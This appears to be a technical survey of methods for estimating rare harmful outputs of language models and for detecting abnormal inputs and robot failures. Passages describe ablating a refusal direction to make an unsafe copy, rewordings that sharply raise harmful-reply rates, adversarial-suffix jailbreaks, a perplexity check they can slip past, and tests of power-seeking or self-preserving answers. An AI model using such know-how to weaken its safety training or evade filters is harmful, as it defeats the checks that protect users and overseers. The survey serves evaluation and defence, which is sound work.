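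The rate also depends on whether the tester varies the prompt. A tester can fix one prompt and measure how often repeated sampling produces a harmful reply, or draw prompts from some range and measure how many of them trigger the behaviour. If one prompt in a million always triggers it, repeating any other prompt will never reveal the problem. Searching for an especially bad prompt won't help if every prompt triggers the behaviour once in a million attempts, because no prompt is worse than the others.

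### One prompt, many replies

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without trying to bypass the safety training. They first generated one reply to each request by always taking the most probable token, then sampled 10,000 replies to each request. A separate model judged which replies were harmful.

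| Model | Requests with a harmful first reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have flagged some of these replies by mistake. A judge that flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the model never produced a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge makes fewer mistakes than that, but the judge's error rate still limits any estimate of rare harm.

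To avoid drawing so many replies, Angell and colleagues sample from an unsafe copy of the model and reweight the harmful replies with the importance-sampling estimator used in off-policy evaluation:

1. Run the model on harmful and harmless requests and take the difference between its average internal activations. This gives a "refusal direction".
2. Remove part of this direction from the activations during generation, which makes refusals less common.
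3. Keep the copy close to the original by mixing in some of the original's token probabilities, or by switching to the original after the first few tokens.
4. Try many settings on a tenth of the requests and keep the one that should give the least noisy estimates.
5. Sample replies from the copy, weight each harmful one by its importance ratio (original over copy), and average over all replies.

Switching back early keeps the weights under control, because every token after the switch has a ratio of one.

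Suppose the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the copy does so half the time. In the ideal case, every harmful reply has a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 replies from the copy are harmful, so the estimate is $250 \times 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001$. With 500 replies from the original, there is a 95% chance that none would be harmful.

In the experiments, the method matched the results of counting harmful replies in 10,000 samples, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for two other faults, flattering the user and making up facts, and saved more samples when the fault was rarer. But the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 samples, so it doesn't check estimates far below $10^{-4}$, such as the $5 \times 10^{-12}$ reported for one request to Phi-4. An estimate can also be much too low if the unsafe copy's harmful replies are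 mostly of one kind and the original's are mostly of another. The spread of the weights might not reveal this error, as with Neal's narrow peak.

Even an accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to how a model behaves in use, because rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's estimated rate from $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ to 0.19. Ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern on a subset of 100 requests. With 100 samples per prompt, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful reply for 5% of the original requests and 31% of their worst rewordings.

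### Forecasting the worst query in a deployment

The risk of a deployment therefore depends heavily on its few worst queries, which a small test will probably miss. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad these queries will be from the worst ones in a much smaller test. They call the chance that a query produces the behaviour its *elicitation probability* $p$, and convert it to a score:

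$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory describes the largest values in big samples. Under this theory, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ approaches a straight line as $\psi$ grows. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

A straight line means that $-\log p$ for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in a hundred typically has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst in a thousand has $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for the worst in 10,000 and 0.1 for the worst in 100,000. A test that sampled one reply to each of the first thousand queries would almost certainly have produced no harmful output.

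Likelihoods make this practical. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues chose one sentence that reveals a key ingredient or step and computed its probability after up to 100,000 different queries, which takes one run of the network per query. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Their straight-line method was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 50, and underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 250, and underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

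Danger can also come from many queries that are each nearly harmless. The chance of at least one harmful reply to $n$ queries is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

which is 63% for 100,000 queries with an elicitation probability of $10^{-5}$ each. For this total risk, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude with 1,000 test queries.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues varied the instructions given to a Claude model and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. But developers most need a forecast when no instruction in the test has pushed the probability above one half, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively.

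The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but attackers adapt. A fit to ten points is also sensitive to chance. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to deployments with billions of queries, but extrapolating from a thousand queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and their experiments covered at most three.

### Rare prompts and a predictable model

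Wu and Hilton had earlier studied a version of the problem in which only the prompt is random. Each token of the prompt is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and the model always outputs its most probable next token. The task is to estimate how often that output is a particular target token. They chose targets with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they had measured with $2^{32}$ (4.3 billion) random prompts. They limited each estimation method to about $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs of the model.

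Two of the methods use importance sampling. One changes the probability of each prompt token according to how much that token raises the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts. Both weight their samples by ratios of prompt probabilities, which the tester knows from designing the prompt distribution, so neither method needs the likelihood of an output.

*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) estimates the chance of a target token without searching for prompts. It records the activations just before the final layer for 65,536 prompts and splits each into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then combines every part with every remainder, which gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target. The estimate is correct only if the two parts are independent.

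The loss in the table is $p/q - \log(p/q) - 1$ for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
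| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

All three methods beat the constant, which stands in for plain sampling, but only slightly. The figures also overstate how well the methods would do in practice. The methods often returned zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have.

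They remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling has to find a prompt that triggers the behaviour. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find a prompt that produces a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

*Multilevel splitting* replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. If $s$ is a score that measures how close an attempt came to the event, and $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$ are rising thresholds that end at the event itself, then

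$$\Pr(s \ge L_K) = \Pr(s \ge L_1) \prod_{k=2}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

The method starts with a population of random attempts and sets the first threshold so that, say, 40% pass. It discards the rest, copies the survivors to restore the population, and changes each copy at random without letting it fall below the threshold. Then it sets the next threshold the same way. Because 40% of attempts pass in each round, fifteen rounds reach a probability of $0.4^{15} \approx 10^{-6}$ without any round depending on a rare event.

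Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem. Their attempts are activations just before the final layer, and the score is the target token's lead over the most likely other token. To change the copies realistically, they need a formula for how activations are distributed, so they fit one to activations from 65,536 random prompts. They also use a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

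| Penalty | Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About equal for both directions | Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| | QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Heavier for underestimates | Splitting | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| | QLD | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |

QLD tends to overestimate, which is the safer error, so it performs better when underestimates count for more. Splitting is closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low. QLD's overestimates seem to come mainly from its fitted formula. In a test on 12 targets with prompts of hexadecimal characters, the standard version underestimated one target by a factor of at least 1,000. When the formula was replaced with a bell curve, which makes extreme activations rarer, 11 of the 12 were underestimated by that much.

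Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD, and it can reach activations that no real prompt produces. The true values are uncertain, since a probability of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to only about four hits in $2^{32}$ prompts. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable targets, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model under the equal penalty. These experiments also don't show that either method works for harmful replies, because the models had at most four layers and the event was always a single token.

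### Using these methods on diffusion models

None of these experiments used a diffusion model, but one can work out what each method would need.

| Method | On a diffusion language model | Through an interface that returns only text |
|---|---|---|
| Counting harmful replies | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Forecast from a fixed sentence's probability | Exact for some samplers; otherwise needs a surrogate | Impossible |
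| Forecast from repeated sampling | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Reweighting replies from an unsafe copy | Needs a record of every generation step | Impossible |
| Reweighting prompts | Needs only prompt probabilities, but gradients are harder to compute | Possible with a search that needs no gradients |
| QLD or splitting on activations | Covers one generation step, not the whole reply | Impossible |
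| Splitting on whole replies | Needs a way to restart from an intermediate step | Possible only if the interface continues partial replies |

Using a surrogate likelihood in a forecast is risky because even a constant error changes the slope of the fitted line. In the earlier example, the worst query in a hundred had a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst in a thousand $10^{-4}$. If the ELBO makes both a hundred times too low, they become $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-6}$. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies the exponent by 0.6 instead of 0.5. The forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is 0.007 instead of 0.1, which is 14 times too low, even though the ELBO still ranks the queries perfectly.

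Reweighting replies from an unsafe copy works better, because the developer can use the probability of the path, meaning all the steps that produced a reply, instead of the probability of the final text. This doesn't bias the estimate, as with image generators. Angell and colleagues propose doing this for reasoning models, with the chain of thought as part of the path, but haven't tested it. It also works for a diffusion language model, even if the sampler overwrites tokens, as long as the developer records each step and can compute its probability.

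The unsafe copy must be able to follow every path the original could take to a harmful reply. If the copy fills in positions according to its own confidence, it may never use the original's order, and the estimate will be too low. A developer could avoid this by letting the original network choose the positions and the copy choose only the tokens. Long paths also make the weights noisier, so switching to the original after the first few steps would probably help.

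For a flow-matching policy that uses randomness only at the start, the problem is the same as Wu and Hilton's, with the starting noise in place of the prompt. The density of the noise is known exactly, so nobody needs to compute how the flow stretches space. Suppose a robot acts dangerously whenever one noise value, drawn from a standard bell curve, exceeds 4, which has a probability of 0.00003. An engineer can instead draw the noise from a bell curve centred on 4 and give each dangerous draw $z$ the weight $e^{8-4z}$. A thousand draws then give the probability to within about 7%, while plain sampling would need seven million for the same accuracy. In a real policy with many noise values, the hard part is finding which combinations are dangerous.

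### Working from samples alone

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude 3.5 Haiku without computed probabilities. They drew 100 replies per query, or 500 for substances where harmful replies were very rare, and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Using up to 1,000 queries, they forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query among up to 10,000 with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst gave an error of 0.47. With a hundred replies per query, sampling can measure only elicitation probabilities of roughly 1% or more, a much narrower range than the sentence probabilities cover, so the 0.17 doesn't show that sampling is more accurate than computing likelihoods. For the share of queries above a given danger threshold, the error was 0.76, about the same as with computed probabilities.

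Sampling also introduces a selection effect. Suppose 1,000 queries all have an elicitation probability of 1%, and a tester draws 100 replies to each. By chance, about 18 queries will produce four or more harmful replies, so the ten highest measurements will all be at least 4%, and the forecast will start from values that are much too high. Drawing fresh replies to the queries that appear worst would correct most of this. Jones and colleagues suggest saving samples by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the worst, and the saved samples could be used for this check.

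Splitting could in principle reach much lower probabilities without any likelihoods if the attempts were whole replies instead of activations. To change a copy, the tester would go back to a random step in its generation, let the model continue from there, and keep the new reply if its score is still above the threshold. The model itself generates the changes, so its probabilities cancel out of the rule for accepting them. With 1,000 replies per round and ten such changes to each, reaching a probability of one in a million would take about 150,000 generations. In the ideal case, the error would be around 15%, for which plain sampling would need 44 million replies. (A deterministic flow-matching policy would need changes to its starting noise, because rerunning its later steps gives the same output.)

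According to Angell and colleagues, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a related random walk over whole replies that favours those a judge scores highly. The experiments measured the readability of simple stories, not harm, which is harder to score in degrees. The judge that Angell and colleagues used for harmful requests returns only five values. If 99.99% of replies are refusals with a score of zero, reaching even the first threshold above zero is a one-in-10,000 event. Splitting would then need a finer score that shows which refusals were closest to compliance.

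## Does a low likelihood reveal an abnormal input or a failing system?

A low likelihood computed from raw pixels is a poor indicator that an image is abnormal. It works much better when the model computes it from features that capture what the image shows. Several newer detectors for robots and images don't use likelihoods and instead work from samples or repeated runs of a network.

A simple way to detect abnormal inputs is to train a generative model on normal ones, compute the log-likelihood of each new input, and raise an alarm if it falls below a threshold. This only requires the likelihoods to rank normal inputs above abnormal ones, but in 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues found that image models often do the reverse. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to CIFAR-10 photos.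 *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) found the same reversal with a diffusion model.

Researchers usually measure a detector by its *AUROC*, the probability that a random foreign input gets a higher alarm score than a random normal one. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a detector that always gets the order wrong scores 0. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) lists an AUROC for Glow, an older image model trained on CIFAR-10, of 0.24 when the foreign pictures are house numbers and 0 when they are a single plain colour.

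### Why foreign pictures can score higher

The most probable point of a distribution can be very unlike anything the distribution produces. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values. For a standard bell curve in that many dimensions, the log-density at a point $x$ is a constant minus $\|x\|^2/2$, so it is highest at the centre. But $\|x\|^2$ averages 3,072 over random samples, so a typical sample lies about 55 units from the centre and has a log-density about 1,536 nats lower. The log-densities of samples have a standard deviation of only 39 nats. A detector that flags low log-densities would rate the centre as the most normal point, although the distribution practically never produces a sample near it.

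Simple pictures also get high likelihoods because each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours. Suppose a model needs an average of 3 bits per value to describe an ordinary photo and 2 bits to describe a smooth one. Over 3,072 values, this raises the smooth picture's log-likelihood by 2,129 nats relative to the ordinary photo's. If the model also treats the smooth picture's subject as a million times rarer, that lowers its log-likelihood by only 13.8 nats. Colour and texture can therefore easily outweigh the subject, even though the subject is what most users want the detector to notice. Ding and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to this kind of low-level detail.

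The choice of coordinates matters too. As the earlier brightness example showed, storing the square of a value can reverse which of two outputs has the higher density. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, connect this to the question of when a likelihood detector is the best possible one. If the distribution of foreign inputs is known, the best score is the ratio

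$$\frac{p_{\text{foreign}}(x)}{p_{\text{normal}}(x)}$$

When foreign inputs are spread evenly over the space, the numerator is constant, and flagging a low $p_{\text{normal}}$ gives the best possible AUROC. But inputs that are spread evenly in one set of coordinates can be bunched up in another, so the proof depends on an assumption about inputs that nobody has seen yet. Järve and colleagues suspect that the assumption always holds in some set of coordinates, but they do not prove it.

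The model may also have learned the wrong density. Its training data contain no images from other distributions, so the densities it assigns to such images depend on how the network extrapolates.

A perfect likelihood would remove only this last problem. It would detect house numbers without error if the normal distribution could never produce one, because their density would then be exactly zero. But if one normal photo in a thousand is almost blank, the probability of such photos is spread over few possible pictures, so each has a very high density. Even with a perfect model, the detector would then classify the frames from a broken camera that sends only blank images as normal.

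### Typicality, ratios and energies

A *typicality test* flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. For a single input, the score is

$$\left|-\log p(x) - H\right|$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over normal data. In the bell-curve example, the centre scores 1,536, while ordinary samples score around 30. The table gives AUROCs from Li and colleagues for models trained on CIFAR-10. The last column uses their own diffusion model, which fits CIFAR-10 much better than Glow does.

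| Foreign pictures | Glow | PixelCNN++ | Earlier typicality test | Typicality test with Li and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| One plain colour | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Random noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The test completely solves the problem with plain colours, but the earlier version still did slightly worse than guessing on house numbers. The improvement to 0.74 suggests that poor density estimates were partly responsible, although the models also differ in design. Li and colleagues used a lower bound instead of the exact log-likelihood, and it was good enough here.

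An abnormal input can still pass if its likelihood is ordinary. For example, the vector (55.4, 0, 0, …, 0) has a typical log-density under the bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, even though its first value is 55 standard deviations from the mean and all the others are zero.

*Likelihood ratios* deal with simple pictures by comparing the main model with a second one that learns what is common to pictures in general, such as smooth areas and edges. Suppose the main model gives a house number a log-likelihood of −4,300 and an ordinary photo −6,400, while the second model gives them −4,250 and −6,450. The main model alone ranks the house number as more normal. Subtracting the second model's values gives −50 for the house number and +50 for the photo, which correctly ranks the photo as more normal. A change of coordinates affects both densities equally, so it cancels. The ratio would be the best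 possible score if the second model matched the foreign data, but a developer has to guess what that model should cover. Replacing both likelihoods with ELBOs also brings back the problem of importance ratios, because the two ELBOs may fall short of the true log-likelihoods by different amounts.

A related correction replaces the second model with a measure of the picture's complexity, such as the size of its compressed file. The correction did not help with diffusion likelihoods in *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where the average AUROC over 12 pairs of datasets was 0.576 with it and 0.584 without it.

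*Energy scores* usually come from a classifier instead of a generative model. If $f_k(x)$ is the classifier's raw output for class $k$, the energy is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

and a high energy raises the alarm. The normalising constant is the same for all inputs, so it cancels. Suppose that one input gives raw outputs of 10, 2 and 1, and another gives 3, −5 and −6. The classifier is 99.95% confident in the first class both times, but the energies are −10 and −3, so the energy score can separate inputs that confidence cannot.

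However, ordinary classifier training does not determine this difference. The training loss depends only on the class probabilities, which stay the same if all the raw outputs for an input rise or fall by the same amount. Energy scores therefore have to be validated on test data, and they require a classifier trained on labelled examples. A true energy-based image model doesn't need labels, but it still has the problem with simple pictures. In Li and colleagues' comparison, one such model had an AUROC of 0.63 for house numbers and 0.30 for plain colours.

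### Likelihoods of features

The most successful way to keep using the likelihood is to compute it on a picture's features instead of its pixels. Features are a list of a few hundred or thousand numbers that describe the picture's content, and the network that produces them is called an *encoder*. Ding and colleagues took existing encoders, trained a small diffusion model on the features of normal pictures, and computed the likelihood of a new picture's features with the probability-flow equation. This is fast because each picture has at most a few thousand features. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card, which could then score 1,500 feature lists per second.

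The main test used ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, as the normal data and four other collections as foreign data. The table shows average AUROCs for three encoders trained without labels, along with two simpler scores. One measures the distance to the nearest normal examples, and the other how much of the feature list lies outside the main directions in which normal features vary.

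| Encoder | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Outside main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |

With a good encoder, the likelihood works about as well as the alternatives. But the choice of encoder matters far more than the choice of score, and measuring distances works nearly as well without a generative model. With MAE's features, the AUROC for iNaturalist pictures of plants and animals was 0.41, worse than guessing. DINOv2's advantage may also come partly from its training data, which are much broader than ImageNet and could include many of the subjects that this test counts as abnormal.

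Järve and colleagues used a smaller encoder and a harder test, distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which contain similar photos but different categories. The feature likelihood had an AUROC of 0.869 when CIFAR-10 was the normal data, but only 0.731 when CIFAR-100 was. They also tried a score that leaves out the divergence, the difficult part of the calculation. This score uses only the density of the noise obtained by running the flow backwards from the features. Its AUROCs were 0.885 and 0.722 respectively, so the full likelihood gave no clear advantage.

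If an abnormality such as a scratched lens doesn't change the encoder's features, no score computed from those features can reveal it. An engineer who needs to detect faulty sensors as well as unfamiliar objects may need a second detector that works on the raw image.

### Scores from the denoising network

A diffusion model can also provide alarm scores that are not likelihoods. The simplest is *reconstruction error*. One adds noise to a picture, has the network remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. A network trained on faces should reconstruct house numbers badly.

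Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that denoising error can fail to distinguish foreign pictures from normal ones, because some foreign pictures are easier to denoise. They split the difference in average error between foreign and normal pictures into two parts. The first comes from applying a network trained on normal pictures to foreign ones, which always raises the error. The second is the difference in how hard the two kinds of picture are to denoise, which can be negative and large enough to outweigh the first.

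*EigenScore* measures the network's uncertainty instead. Many clean pictures could have led to the same noisy one, and their spread is related to how strongly the ideal network's output reacts to small changes in its input. If $D$ is the network and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x \mid x_{\text{noisy}}) = \sigma^2\, \nabla D(x_{\text{noisy}})$$

Shoushtari and colleagues nudge the input and compare outputs to estimate the few largest eigenvalues of this matrix, which measure the spread in the directions where it is greatest. They then add up the results over several noise levels.

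A one-dimensional example shows why the two scores can disagree. Suppose normal data are always +1 or −1, with equal probability, and a foreign input is 0. The ideal network outputs the average of +1 and −1, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy input. The table gives the average squared error and the average variance of the clean value, as computed by this network.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Error, normal | Error, foreign | Variance, normal | Variance, foreign |
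|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

With a lot of noise, the network can't distinguish +1 from −1 and outputs something near 0, which happens to be the right answer for the foreign input. The error is then smaller for the foreign input than for the normal ones, which is the wrong order, but the variance is still larger for the foreign input, as it should be. Javid and colleagues prove this for a more general version of the example, in which normal data lie on two parallel sheets and foreign data lie halfway between them. However, the theorem guarantees only the order. At the highest noise level in the table, the two variances are almost equal and would be useless in practice.

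The general case for EigenScore is weaker than Shoushtari and colleagues suggest. They show that a network trained on normal data makes larger errors on foreign pictures than a network trained on those pictures would. But a detector has to compare a single network's results on foreign pictures with its results on normal ones. If normal data follow a single bell curve, the variance is the same for every input, so EigenScore detects nothing.

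DUO combines reconstruction error with a sensitivity score similar to EigenScore's. It measures sensitivity at an intermediate layer, which may show signs of abnormality that later layers cancel out. To choose the layer without foreign data, it finds the one that best separates normal pictures from their rotated and flipped copies. It then uses normal data to put both scores on a common scale and takes their weighted sum. The next table shows some of Javid and colleagues' results, with the normal dataset named first. CelebA contains photos of celebrities' faces, and the average covers all 12 pairs of the four datasets.

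| Score | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / CelebA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.558 | 0.545 | 0.484 | 0.584 |
| Typicality test | 0.558 | 0.714 | 0.464 | 0.701 |
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.618 | 0.944 | 0.496 | 0.817 |
| EigenScore | 0.880 | 0.810 | 0.427 | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.876 | 0.986 | 0.544 | 0.897 |

The average for EigenScore is lower than the 0.869 in its paper, mostly because of one pair, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, for which Shoushtari and colleagues report 0.700. In their tests of individual settings, that pair scored 0.43 to 0.59 and the overall average was 0.81 to 0.84, so the lower average is probably closer to what a new user would get.

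DUO is also much faster than EigenScore, needing 197 network runs and 0.28 seconds per picture compared with about 7,000 runs and 9.48 seconds. On 64-by-64 ImageNet photos, its average AUROC was 0.882, against 0.732 for EigenScore. But its result for CIFAR-100 and CelebA is close to guessing, so a high average doesn't guarantee it will catch the particular abnormality a user is worried about.

### Why robots rarely use action likelihoods

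It seems natural to raise an alarm when a robot's policy assigns a low likelihood to its next action. One obstacle is that this likelihood is difficult to compute for diffusion and flow-matching policies.

There is also a more basic problem. The robot draws its actions from the policy itself, so they are usually typical of that policy, even when the policy is wrong. Averaged over the policy's own actions,

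$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\right] = H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$$

so the average only measures how spread out the possible actions are. A policy that confidently steers into a wall gives that action a high likelihood. Exact likelihoods would therefore add little to what an engineer can learn by drawing several actions and comparing them.

*FAIL-Detect*, a system from Toyota Research Institute, mainly checks whether the robot's observations are familiar. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train a separate flow-matching model on camera features and joint positions from successful demonstrations. Running this flow backwards turns a familiar observation into a vector $z$ that resembles Gaussian noise. Their preferred score, logpZO, is $\|z\|^2$, which is large when $z$ is improbable as noise. Like the shortcut that Järve and colleagues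 tried, it leaves out the divergence. Only high scores trigger the alarm, so it would miss an abnormal observation that the flow maps close to zero.

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and two tasks with a physical two-armed robot (folding a towel and cleaning up a spill). They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm. With the best score for each case, balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot, but an engineer wouldn't know in advance which score that was. No score was always best, but logpZO was among the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation.

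A policy can also fail when its observations look familiar. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes *STAC*, a method that checks whether the policy keeps changing its plans. Many robot policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. STAC draws many plans at each step and measures the statistical distance between the old and new distributions over the shared period. If a robot is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or right at both steps, the distributions match, even though two individual plans might go in opposite directions. If nearly all plans switch from left to right, the distance is large. STAC adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

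In a test where a robot pushed a chair, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. STAC is much worse at detecting policies that stick to a bad plan, and caught only 44% of failures in simulations designed to produce this behavior. Agia therefore adds a vision-language model, which watches video of the robot to judge whether it is making progress. Together, STAC and the vision-language model caught 93% of those simulated failures. In the chair task, they caught all 10 failures, still with one false alarm.

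*FIPER* requires evidence from both observations and actions. For observations, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, train a small network on successful runs to imitate the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialised network. The imitation is less accurate for unfamiliar observations, so the mismatch between the two networks' outputs serves as an alarm score. For actions, they draw a batch of plans, bin the values at each time step and estimate the entropy.

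Entropy suits this purpose better than variance, because variance can be lower for a confused policy than for one choosing between two valid actions. Suppose the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, so half of the proposed steering angles are −30 degrees and half are +30. The standard deviation is 30 degrees, but the angles occupy only two bins, so the entropy is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If a confused policy spreads its angles evenly between −30 and +30 over ten bins, the standard deviation falls to 17 degrees while the entropy rises to $\log 10 \approx 2.30$.

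### Setting the threshold from successful runs

All three methods set their thresholds without examples of failure, which are dangerous to collect and too varied to cover. They use *conformal prediction*, which limits false alarms by choosing the threshold from past scores. In the simplest version, an engineer records the highest score reached in each of $n$ successful runs and uses the largest as the threshold. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, each of the $n+1$ runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most $1/(n+1)$.

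With 10 runs, the limit is 9%, and a 5% guarantee requires at least 19. Agia had only 10 calibration runs for the chair task, and Römer and colleagues had 10 for each of their two physical tasks. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many failures the detector will catch, since a threshold so high that the alarm never sounds would satisfy it.

FAIL-Detect and FIPER let the threshold vary during a run, since some stages of a task normally produce higher scores than others. The next table shows FIPER's average results on five tasks, two of them with physical robots. The false-alarm guarantee covers the conformal band but not the simpler threshold, which takes a quantile of the scores separately at each moment.

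| Alarm sounds when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Separate quantile at each moment | 91% | 65% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 72% | 84% |
| Either score is high | Conformal band | 98% | 18% |

The first row is the version that Römer and colleagues present as their main result. It achieved a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC on the same tasks. However, they chose each method's threshold type and time window by its performance across these tasks, so results on a new task may be worse. That choice also required runs that failed, although training and threshold calibration used no failure data.

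When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detection rate is good. If a robot succeeds in 95 of 100 runs, the first version would catch 4 or 5 of the 5 failures but also interrupt about 33 successful runs, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. This may be acceptable if an alarm only pauses the robot, but hardly if a person has to check the robot each time.

Thresholds can also stop working when conditions change, which is when the detector matters most. Xu and colleagues calibrated FAIL-Detect on ordinary runs, then gave the physical robot a towel that was crumpled or a new colour. Most scores then flagged too many successful runs, in some cases nearly all. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the changed conditions helped, but engineers can collect such runs only for changes they already know about. In simulation, the original thresholds still worked well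 after the camera shifted by 10 centimetres.

An anomaly score can help prevent failures as well as detect them. *GUARD* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses logpZO as part of a reward that steers a flow-matching policy back towards familiar situations. The average success rate on four simulated tasks with a robot hand was 96%, 21 percentage points above the best alternative. But a robot that has learned to keep a score low may also keep it low while failing, so the alarm should use a different score.

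### Perplexity as a check on prompts

The usual likelihood detector for text flags prompts with high perplexity, meaning that their tokens typically have low probability. It can detect attacks that append a string of seemingly random tokens, found by an automatic search, to a harmful request to make a chatbot comply. These strings have very high perplexity because a language model can hardly predict any of their tokens.

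The check has to look at short stretches of the prompt. Suppose a prompt has 200 ordinary tokens with a typical probability of 1/20, followed by 20 attack tokens with a typical probability of 1/10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 35, which would be unremarkable for a technical question, but the perplexity of the last 20 tokens alone is 10,000.

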